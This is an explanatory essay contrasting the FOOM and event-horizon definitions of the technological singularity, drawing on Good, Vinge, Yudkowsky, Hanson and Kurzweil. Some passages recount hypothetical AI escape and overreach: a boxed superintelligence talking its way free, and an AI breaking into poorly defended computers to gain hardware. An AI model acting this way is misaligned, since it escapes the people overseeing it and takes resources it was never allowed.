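# FOOM and the Event Horizon: Two Definitions of the Technological Singularity

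## Where did the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history when minds greater than human appear and ordinary human life is no longer a guide to what comes next. Writers on the future have used the phrase since the 1980s for two different claims. The first is that a machine that can improve its own design will get better at improving it and soon leave people far behind. This is nicknamed FOOM, after the noise of something going off. The second, called the event-horizon thesis after a term from the physics of black holes, is that people living before greater minds start making the decisions cannot predict or understand what happens afterward.

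Either claim could be true without the other. A machine might surpass human ability in a week and still do exactly what its builders expected. Or machines might overtake people over fifty years and end up running a world that nobody had been able to imagine.

The claim about speed goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion". The claim about knowledge comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge first published it in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Its best-known version is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

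### Von Neumann's conversation

The word "singularity" is older than either claim. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped to plan the first electronic computers, died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls one of von Neumann's conversations with friends, about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

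That sentence is the only evidence of what von Neumann believed about a singularity, and it is weak. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not say when the conversation took place or which of them brought up the word. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had rushed the first draft to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines, and the one before it is about von Neumann's worry that a future civilization might care less about abstract science.

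In *The Singularity is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) attributes the wording of the remark to von Neumann himself, leaves out the phrase about changes in human life, and takes the rest to be the first mention of the Singularity as a rupture in history.

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" can also be read more mathematically. An essential singularity of a complex function is a point near which the function comes as close as you like to every possible value. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's political forecasts as a sort of analytic continuation from his knowledge of history. Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and it cannot be carried through an essential singularity. If Ulam meant the two remarks to fit together, the word was about the limits of forecasting from the start, though he may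 simply have liked the phrase.

### Two borrowed images

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a function grows without limit near it or has no value there. Kurzweil's example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. The function exceeds any given number for a small enough positive x, though it never reaches infinity.

Physicists adopted the word "singularity" for black holes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* defines a black hole as a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape. General relativity puts a singularity at its centre, where matter has zero volume and infinite density. The event horizon lies some distance out from the centre. Signals can cross it inward but not outward, so an observer who stays outside never learns what happens within.

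Nothing is infinite at the horizon itself. In the coordinates that physicists first used for a black hole, the equations did blow up there, and LibreTexts, an online physics textbook, credits a change of coordinates found in 1958 with showing that the trouble lay in the coordinates and not in the black hole. Someone falling through might notice nothing special about the surroundings. (With bad luck, the difference in gravity between head and feet would have been fatal already.)

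The mathematical singularity fits the claim about speed, because a graph of a machine's ability over time would climb the way 1/x does near zero. The event horizon fits the claim about knowledge, because it is the part of a black hole that hides things from outsiders. "Singularity" is therefore a slightly unfortunate name for Vinge's idea. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, proposes "event horizon" as the better term for Kurzweil's version too, and adds that the horizon always appears further down to someone falling in. If the same were true of history, people could live through the whole change without noticing a crossing, because the limit of what they could foresee would keep moving ahead of them.

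Vinge had both images in mind, though he used the mathematical one loosely. In his conference notes, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) explains that nothing need become infinite. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, and from physics the idea that what comes after is intrinsically harder to know than the results of earlier advances. Kurzweil also compares the Singularity to an event horizon but draws a milder conclusion. He argues that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without visiting one, and that people today can reason in the same way about what lies beyond the Singularity. The comparison is imperfect because a real event horizon blocks every signal as a matter of physical law, whereas forecasts fail by degrees and some parts of the future are much easier to predict than others.

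### Machine intelligence, superintelligence and takeoff

Machine intelligence means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do, at about human level or above. The definition doesn't cover how fast the machine improves. A machine that matched a good engineer at engineering and a good lawyer at law would qualify even if it got only slightly better over the next thirty years. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual activity.

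Recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement adds to the ability to make the next, might lead from one to the other. This process can speed up, hold a steady pace or fizzle out. Suppose an AI system finds a way to make itself 10% better at research. If the next improvement of that size is only a little harder to find, the better system finds it sooner than it found the last one, and the process speeds up. If it is twice as hard to find, the process slows down, even though the system is more capable than before.

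An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until it leaves human ability far behind, whether quickly or slowly, in one place or many. FOOM is the strong form, an explosion that is sudden and very large. People who discuss it usually picture it happening inside a single system or project.

The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. Vinge calls a takeoff hard if it takes a few days or even hours, which he thought "tailor made for nightmares". He calls it soft if it takes years, which might leave time to plan and to get on good terms with the new minds. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, separates how fast a takeoff happens from where it happens. A takeoff is local if one machine or small group pulls away from everyone else, and global if the whole economy speeds up together. A fast takeoff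 could in principle be local or global.

### Growing fast and growing to infinity

A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same length of time. If it doubles every ten years, it is about a thousand times larger after a century and about a million times larger after two, but it never becomes infinite. People often call any steep curve exponential, which is somewhat misleading here.

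If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes ten years, then the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. The total never passes twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year twenty, and on that date the equation has no finite value. This is a finite-time singularity, a singularity in the literal mathematical sense. Sandberg finds that growth equations tend to behave like this when they include increasing returns, meaning that a larger stock of knowledge makes further knowledge more than proportionally easier to produce.

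The best-known example concerns population, not AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity in 2026, and they put a specific day, Friday 13 November, in the title of their article in *Science*. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the curve fit well for three decades, until the population began to fall behind it in about 1993. Growth had already started to slow in the 1970s. By October 2026 the global birth rate was slightly less than half what it had been in 1960.

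A curve of this shape can still describe real growth for a time. Von Foerster's matched the human population for a long time, until birth rates fell, which the curve did not predict. Sandberg compares such curves to theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Physicists still use those theories and treat the infinities as a sign of where the theory fails. He complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, when hardly anyone in it expects infinite progress. The same reasoning should also trouble anyone who wants to use a growth curve to predict what will happen at the date it points to, because the curve is least trustworthy near that date.

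### Kurzweil and accelerating change

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and sorts them into three main groups. These are the intelligence explosion, the prediction horizon (his name for the limit on foresight), and accelerating change, whose best-known proponent is Kurzweil.

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so technology as a whole keeps speeding up, as biological evolution did before it. No single self-improving machine has to start the process. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate about a thousandfold,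 and on this basis he expects the twenty-first century to bring something like 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's main historical evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, which plots the gap between each event and the next against how long ago it happened. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, with gaps that shrink from two billion years to fourteen years. One objection is that people remember more events from the recent past, which would shorten the recent gaps regardless of the actual pace of change. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists by different compilers show the same trend. This is evidence that he didn't just pick events that fit his argument, but it is weaker evidence against a bias that all the compilers might share.

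The data also do little to settle whether change will keep accelerating, because people have fitted very different curves to them. Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected such turning points, used an S-shaped curve that puts the present near the midpoint, after which change slows down. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and got his doubling every decade. Modis later published a critique of Kurzweil's method.

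Kurzweil expects AI to match humans by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they created. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

Kurzweil is clear that growth rates stay finite throughout, including in 2045, and that the curve has no break. The change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds, because by then the curve would be, in his phrase, nearly vertical. But an exponential curve has no point at which it turns vertical, and drawing it on a taller scale moves the apparent bend to a later date. Choosing 2045 or any other year therefore requires a decision about how much growth counts as a singularity, because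 the date can't be read from the curve's shape.

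## What is the FOOM scenario and how is it supposed to work?

In the FOOM scenario, machines keep designing better machines until they are far more capable than people. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already called this an "explosion". He thought machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

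### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument that follows is very short. With its steps written out, it goes like this:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
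3. So the machine is far better at designing machines than the people who built it.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is ultraintelligent too, so it can also design a better one, and so on.
6. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

Step 3 is true by definition. Step 4 is probably true but not certain, because a machine might be a better designer than its builders and still find nothing in their design worth changing. Step 6 is the weakest, because a series of machines can keep improving forever without becoming much more capable. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches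 120.

Good's argument for an explosion depends on the unstated premise that each step is about as easy for the machine taking it as the previous step was for the machine before it. The problems can get harder, as long as the machines get better at solving them at least as quickly. Whether they would depends on how quickly returns diminish, which the definition of ultraintelligence doesn't settle.

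The argument also begins with a machine that is already far beyond people. The British scientist B. V. Bowden argued on television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this. If going beyond human level cost a thousand times more, step 1 might never happen.

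Good didn't say how long an intelligence explosion would take, and he described one kind of self-improvement as gradual, which people don't now associate with FOOM. He was responding to a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

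He was more definite about the date. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which ended without one. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (People who quote the line often drop the condition.)

### More than one improvement for each improvement

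In a short post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a core claim about the intelligence explosion from a strong one. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. This would apply to people with computers wired into their brains as well as to machines. The strong claim, which puts a number on Good's missing premise, is that the loop "goes FOOM" because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

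If this average, k, is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, those lead to 0.81 more, and the total is 10, counting the original. For any k below 1 the total is 1/(1 − k), so 0.99 gives 100 improvements and 0.999 gives 1,000. If k is exactly 1, improvements continue at the same rate indefinitely. If k is above 1, each round brings more improvements than the last, and only the laws of physics limit the total.

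A process with k below 1 can still go a long way. If k is 0.99, one improvement leads to a hundred in total, counting itself, and if each makes the machine 10% better, together they make it almost 14,000 times better. A process with k above 1 can also be slow. If k is 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes 693 rounds to double, which is about a month if each round takes an hour but nearly sixty years if each takes a month. Yudkowsky has a separate reason for expecting speed, which is that progress would run at the pace of transistors instead of neurons.

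### The reactor under the football stands

The following year Yudkowsky argued about this online with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, including a post in which Yudkowsky retells the story of the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team built it by piling up layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court beneath the University of Chicago's football stadium. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers.

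On 2 December 1942, with layer fifty-seven in place, Fermi had the last neutron-absorbing control rod pulled out a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as the formula for k below 1 predicts. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept climbing. Yudkowsky, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, gives k as 1.0006, with the intensity doubling every two minutes. He contrasts this with a k of 0.9994, which is only about a tenth of a percent lower. At 0.9994 each neutron leads to fewer than 1,700 in all, but at 1.0006 the number keeps growing until the rod is put back.

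The figures are consistent. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the intensity doubles in about 1,155 rounds of fission, so a doubling time of two minutes means each round takes about a tenth of a second. That is very slow for neutrons. Most of them come out as soon as an atom splits, but a small share come out seconds later, as the fragments decay. The factor in Fermi's pile was above 1 only with these late neutrons included, so the reaction could grow no faster than they arrived. It grew slowly enough that the physicists could watch the pen on the chart recorder, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

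The comparison is a good illustration of a threshold, where a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the outcome, but a poor one of the idea that crossing the threshold must be sudden. Yudkowsky himself calls the analogy inexact for a different reason. A uranium atom splits the same way every time, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, so he did not expect an AI's progress to follow a smooth, calculable curve. He thought it still made sense to ask what the average k was over the process as a whole.

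### Why a compiler stops

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from 1 December 2008 in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, Yudkowsky predicts a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he means weeks or hours, not years or decades. FOOM refers to the size of the increase, which leaves the AI far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

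Some readers told Yudkowsky that humanity had been improving itself in this way for thousands of years. He disagreed. Natural selection built the brain, and people used their brains to invent science and used science to build bridges, but none of this changed how neurons store a memory. Now suppose someone gives an AI system an ordinary programming problem, such as finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and start the next problem with a better mind.

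Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who owns $100 of bonds at 10% and spends the interest receives $10 a year, so the total after t years is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to the amount they already hold. The equation is then dy/dt = my, where m is the interest rate, and y grows exponentially. After thirty years, the first person has received $300 in interest, while the second has earned about $1,645 with interest compounded yearly. Yudkowsky uses these equations to explain why he distrusts past trends, which came from a world where the feedback loop was still open. He does not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

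Closing the loop is not enough, though, as his own counterexamples show. An optimizing compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. If a programmer runs one on its own code, the compiler becomes perhaps 50% faster. Running the faster compiler on the same code again gains nothing, because it makes the same improvements, only more quickly. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, got a little further. It improved some of the rules it used for changing rules, and the improved rules led to a few more changes before progress stalled.

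Yudkowsky argues that these programs stopped improving because they were far weaker designers than the people who wrote them and ran out of the few kinds of change they could make. An AI that went FOOM would have to find new kinds itself. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted the next day, his test is whether an AI could rewrite both its own code and the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. He guessed that this ability would appear when a system was close to handling everything that human researchers do, but admitted that he did not much trust the guess.

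One of the first readers to comment on *Hard Takeoff* thought it described the wrong kind of machine. The reader wrote that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimized, and that its mind would be a vast collection of learned numbers, which the AI might understand no better than people understand their own neurons. That is a fair description of today's systems. Another reader answered that an AI would not have to edit itself if it could write a better one, and that it makes no difference whether the new AI counts as the same machine.

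The second reader's version is closer to Good's, in which each machine designs the next, and it is the version researchers now discuss most. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so these systems might keep speeding up their own progress even without more chips. Forethought calls this plausible, a much weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably".

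### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to improve itself at a pace people could comfortably follow, such as doubling its ability every few years. Each improvement affects the AI's ability to make the next, so small differences in the returns build up. If the returns diminish a little too quickly, the process dies out, as it does with the compiler, and if they diminish too slowly, it keeps accelerating. Steady progress would require them to diminish at exactly the right rate, even as the AI acquired new hardware and new ideas. Yudkowsky called this narrow range the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and expected any real AI to miss it.

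Yudkowsky's evidence that the AI's improvement would speed up rather than stall comes mostly from evolution. Natural selection blindly improved brains over hundreds of millions of years, and as far as he could see, it did not slow down on the way to human beings. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. If better designs had become drastically harder to find, he reasoned, the last stretch should have taken far longer or needed a far larger brain. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns below the human level. But FOOM is mainly about what happens above that level, and Yudkowsky concedes that an intelligent designer might run into diminishing returns where evolution did not.

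A reader named Phil pointed out a tension in the argument: *Hard Takeoff* rules out a moderate pace, yet denies that any mathematics can predict the course of a takeoff numerically. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. An astronomer may be unable to calculate an asteroid's exact path and still know that few paths would hit Earth. Similarly, he wrote, most places in the universe are much too hot or much too cold for people, and a speed that suits people should be just as rare.

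That would be a strong reply if an AI's speed were random, like the temperature of a random place in the universe. Phil answered that it isn't, because the AI starts out on human time. People do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and even a very capable AI would depend for a while on the human economy to build its parts. This seems right about the beginning of a takeoff, but it leaves open what happens once the AI needs people less.

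Another reader noticed that the bond equation has no "keyhole," or narrow range of values required for steady growth. The interest rate m can take any value, and money at 10% doubles about every seven years without stalling or exploding. The case for "flatline or FOOM" therefore depends on returns that change as the AI improves, and Yudkowsky gives no equation for those. He offers an intuition about how such systems behave and two examples of programs that stalled, but no example of one that took off.

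### What a mind gains from being software

Besides the loop, the argument about speed rests on advantages that a mind would have simply because it ran on a computer. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list several in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Such a mind could use more hardware than fits inside a skull, and think faster. It could make copies of itself, and copies with the same goals would waste less effort on disagreements than people do. It could also edit its own workings.

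Copying may be the easiest of these to underrate. Each new human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, but once one AI system has learned the job, a second takes only as long as copying the files, provided a computer is free to run it. A machine could also test a risky edit on a copy of itself and delete the copy if the edit did harm, which a person can't do with a brain.

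*Hard Takeoff* compares neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second, with 2008 processors, which ran at two billion cycles a second. The ratio is twenty million, but a computer would not necessarily think twenty million times faster, because the brain does an enormous number of things at once. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel work only made up for the slowness of neurons, but one reader told him flatly that he was wrong about the brain. Yudkowsky also argued that enlarging one mind may achieve more than adding minds of the same size. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to one scientist who has read everything they have read.

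Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware could also set off the loop. An AI running on a thousand processors might be improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. Suppose it then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents many more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five. Each new improvement also runs on all the new machines, so it is more likely to lead to others, and k might rise from just below 1 to just above. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. Computing power that is already available when an AI learns to use it is called a hardware overhang. Its effect depends on how much is available, and a project that already uses most of the hardware it can get has less to gain.

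Any machine intelligence that ran on ordinary computers would have all of these advantages, even if it never improved itself. They are reasons to think such machines could do a lot of work quickly, but they don't show that the work would include finding one improvement after another.

### Four claims in one

FOOM combines four claims: AI improves AI in a feedback loop, the gains accelerate, they come suddenly, and they stay inside one project. People often argue for one of these claims and take the others for granted.

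A feedback loop requires very little, and even Eurisko had one for a while. For the gains to accelerate, the loop has to keep finding improvements faster and faster until the system far exceeds human ability, and Good's missing premise matters for this step.

Acceleration can still be slow by human standards. An investor who reinvests at 10% earns more every year, but the money takes about seven years to double. The claim that FOOM would be sudden therefore requires separate arguments, such as the speed of computers, a hardware overhang or the keyhole argument, and these are weaker than the case for the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky said that most people who rejected his scenario rejected its suddenness.

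Hanson objected mainly to the claim that one project would get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's first argument for this claim in 2008 was that the early improvements could not spread to human brains, because nobody would know how to modify a brain until the AI was already superintelligent. That is a reason to expect humans to fall behind, but a rival project could still copy the improvements or might already have found them.

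## What is the event-horizon idea, and what does it say cannot be known?

Vinge set out the event-horizon idea in a 1983 *Omni* piece of about 900 words, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the change that would follow to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, because nobody could see into it, and he expected the world to become something people could not understand.

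Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist. He thought the prospect already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge ran into this difficulty early. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. When he later tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

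Vinge thought of the argument on a scientific panel in 1982, where he first used the phrase "technological singularity". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled thinking that things would be very different soon after a machine reached human level. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable". People can make some sense of where technology is heading because other people decide its direction, and Vinge expected people to lose that advantage.

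His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is about people who missed the event because they spent centuries in "bobbles", which cut them off from time. They come out to find everyone else gone. They work out that inventions that used to take years had been arriving in months, and then in days, before the record stopped. In the novel, as quoted in *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999), the Singularity is a place "where extrapolation breaks down". Anyone trying to understand what lies past it would need different models, which human minds are not intelligent enough to grasp.

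In 1993 Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to plausible technology, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place what lay beyond it millions of years ahead, but now even an empire within the solar system seemed to lie beyond it. In notes from 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he added that writers had tricks for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. One of his own was to set stories in a "Slow Zone", where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

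This is evidence that something is hard to imagine, but weaker evidence that it is hard to forecast. A novel needs scenes, motives and dialogue, and a writer who failed at all of those could still correctly predict whether anyone survives.

### Four routes and a deadline

The 1993 essay gives four ways greater minds might arise. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single greater mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Because of this last route, Vinge's idea does not strictly depend on AI. He thought that enhancing people was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

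He expected one of the four to succeed within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years already, so Vinge committed himself to dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He told Reason magazine more than a dozen years later that he stood by this, though he added that it might not happen at all. (He was right about 2005.)

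The dates came mostly from trends in hardware, and experts disagreed widely about how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so the gap could be a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the gap was that large, hardware might stop improving before any machine developed a mind.

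In 2003 Vinge added what he by then considered the strongest argument against his prediction, which was that people might get the necessary hardware but never learn to organize it into a mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, making hardware ten times better adds a fixed amount to the software's effectiveness, so making it a thousand times better adds only three times that amount.

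### Two ideas in one essay

Vinge argues that people's existing models will stop working at the Singularity, and that from then on "a new reality rules". He supports this by comparing humans with other animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each attempt has to be tested in the real world. People can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that minds able to do this at much higher speeds would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

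As it stands, this is an argument about speed. To conclude that what follows is unknowable, Vinge also needs the other half of the comparison, that animals don't understand human affairs. When he asks what happens a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he answers that he has "only analogies to point to", and the one he gives is the rise of humankind. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he also considers the printing press, agriculture and fire, but still thinks the rise of humankind is perhaps the closest analogy.

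In the 1993 essay, Vinge also predicts something very like FOOM. He quotes Good's argument, expects greater minds to create still greater ones on ever shorter timescales, and calls the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He says in one place that the essence of the Singularity is superhumanity and in another that it is the intellectual runaway, so readers had some justification for taking either idea as the definition.

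On the event-horizon view, the presence of greater-than-human minds makes the future unknowable, however those minds arrive. The runaway is a separate idea, which gives a reason to think that minds only slightly above the human level would not stay there for long.

### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being superhuman while arguing that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He supposes that you are confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge argues that over some years of your time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

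He calls this weak superhumanity, meaning a mind like a human one but faster. He thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years of thinking. Later in the essay he suggests that this is because a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which speed alone would not produce. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give the dog any human insight. He clearly expects not, but he allows that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

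Only strongly superhuman intelligence supports the claim of unknowability. A human-like mind running a million times faster than a person could do about 114 years of work in an hour. If it spent that hour on mathematics, people outside could no more predict the results than someone in 1900 could have predicted the year 2014. They might need decades to read the proofs, but they could follow each one, because a mind like theirs wrote it. A strongly superhuman mind might produce work that nobody could follow, however long they spent on it.

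Vinge later applied the distinction to uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) counts simple uploads as only weakly superhuman, even when they run at high speed, because they "would not become much greater within themselves".

The dog example shows that more time does not always make up for a limited mind, but humans may not be limited in the same way. Hanson, among others, argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in outline. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

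### Where the label came from

*FAI FAQ draft*, a draft explanation of the Singularity, credited Vinge with the term "event horizon". A reader pointed out in the comments that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither a black hole nor its horizon, and asked whether he had made the comparison somewhere else. He had made one in *Omni*, but only with the centre of a black hole, not the horizon around it.

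Stewart Brand, a writer and editor, was apparently the first to use the phrase "event horizon" for Vinge's idea. He had asked Vinge for an article for the *Whole Earth Review*, which published a revised version of Vinge's essay at the end of 1993. In his introduction to Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, Brand wondered whether people were approaching an "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable.

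By October 1997 people were arguing by email about whether the event-horizon metaphor fit. Ramez Naam, later a science-fiction writer, preferred "event fog", in which prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks. Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* that after a few rounds of improving itself a superintelligence would be "twenty trillion lightyears into the cloud". It would then hardly matter how gradually the fog thickened. This defense of the horizon assumes an intelligence explosion. Without rapid self-improvement, Naam's fog looks like the better metaphor.

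Vinge himself had doubts about the term "horizon". In September 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiasts for radical technology. One member argued in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* that people would become more intelligent as the event approached, so they could imagine more and would never find themselves beyond the horizon.

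In a 19 September post in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) agreed that someone who became greater than human would be right to see the change as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity". "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which flexible human minds had coped with, whereas he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests a traveller who arrives as the same person. A child could be called an enhanced embryo, but Vinge thought the change was too large for that description to fit.

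Some people now use "event horizon" to mean a point of no return. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, remarked, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reads the phrase this way. A real event horizon is both a point of no return and a limit on what outsiders can see, but a change can be irreversible and still foreseeable. For example, someone who has just stepped off a roof cannot go back but can see what will happen next.

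### Vinge's milder claim

In the mid-1990s Vinge still put his view in absolute terms. Elon University has a record of a *Wired* interview, dated 1995, in which he said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

He was more careful in the 1998 discussion. Vinge reduced his position to two claims:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence looks plausible.
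2. Superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Neither claim mentions self-improvement or speed. Hard and soft takeoffs come up only afterward, as different ways that events might go.

The second claim is that people could not understand some of what superhuman minds produce, even after a patient explanation. Nobody in 1700 could have predicted the telephone, but a patient person could have explained one to someone of that time in an afternoon. If Vinge is right, this inability to understand would be new, though his claim is much weaker than saying that nobody can know anything.

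The event-horizon idea also leaves room for guessing. Vinge wrote that the form of the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted", and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting he had no business doing so. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" stopped smart people from thinking past a certain point, and had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try. Vinge replied that speculation was fun and, if the takeoff was soft, "a matter of life and death".

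Hanson was disappointed, and in a post reprinted in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection from the mailing list, he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This is a little unfair, since the second claim is about what kind of changes they would be. But Vinge gave no way to measure how understandable an advance is, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

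Vinge said his intuition still supported the strong version, though over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In that view, a superhuman mind might contain a vast internal organization that sifts and combines information, while the part that makes the decisions is not much deeper than a person. To an observer, it would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the discussion, thought large companies already worked like this, with a human chief executive making decisions based on more analysis than any one person could do. If superhuman minds were like companies, people would find them baffling in places but not impenetrable.

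### Where will Deep Blue move?

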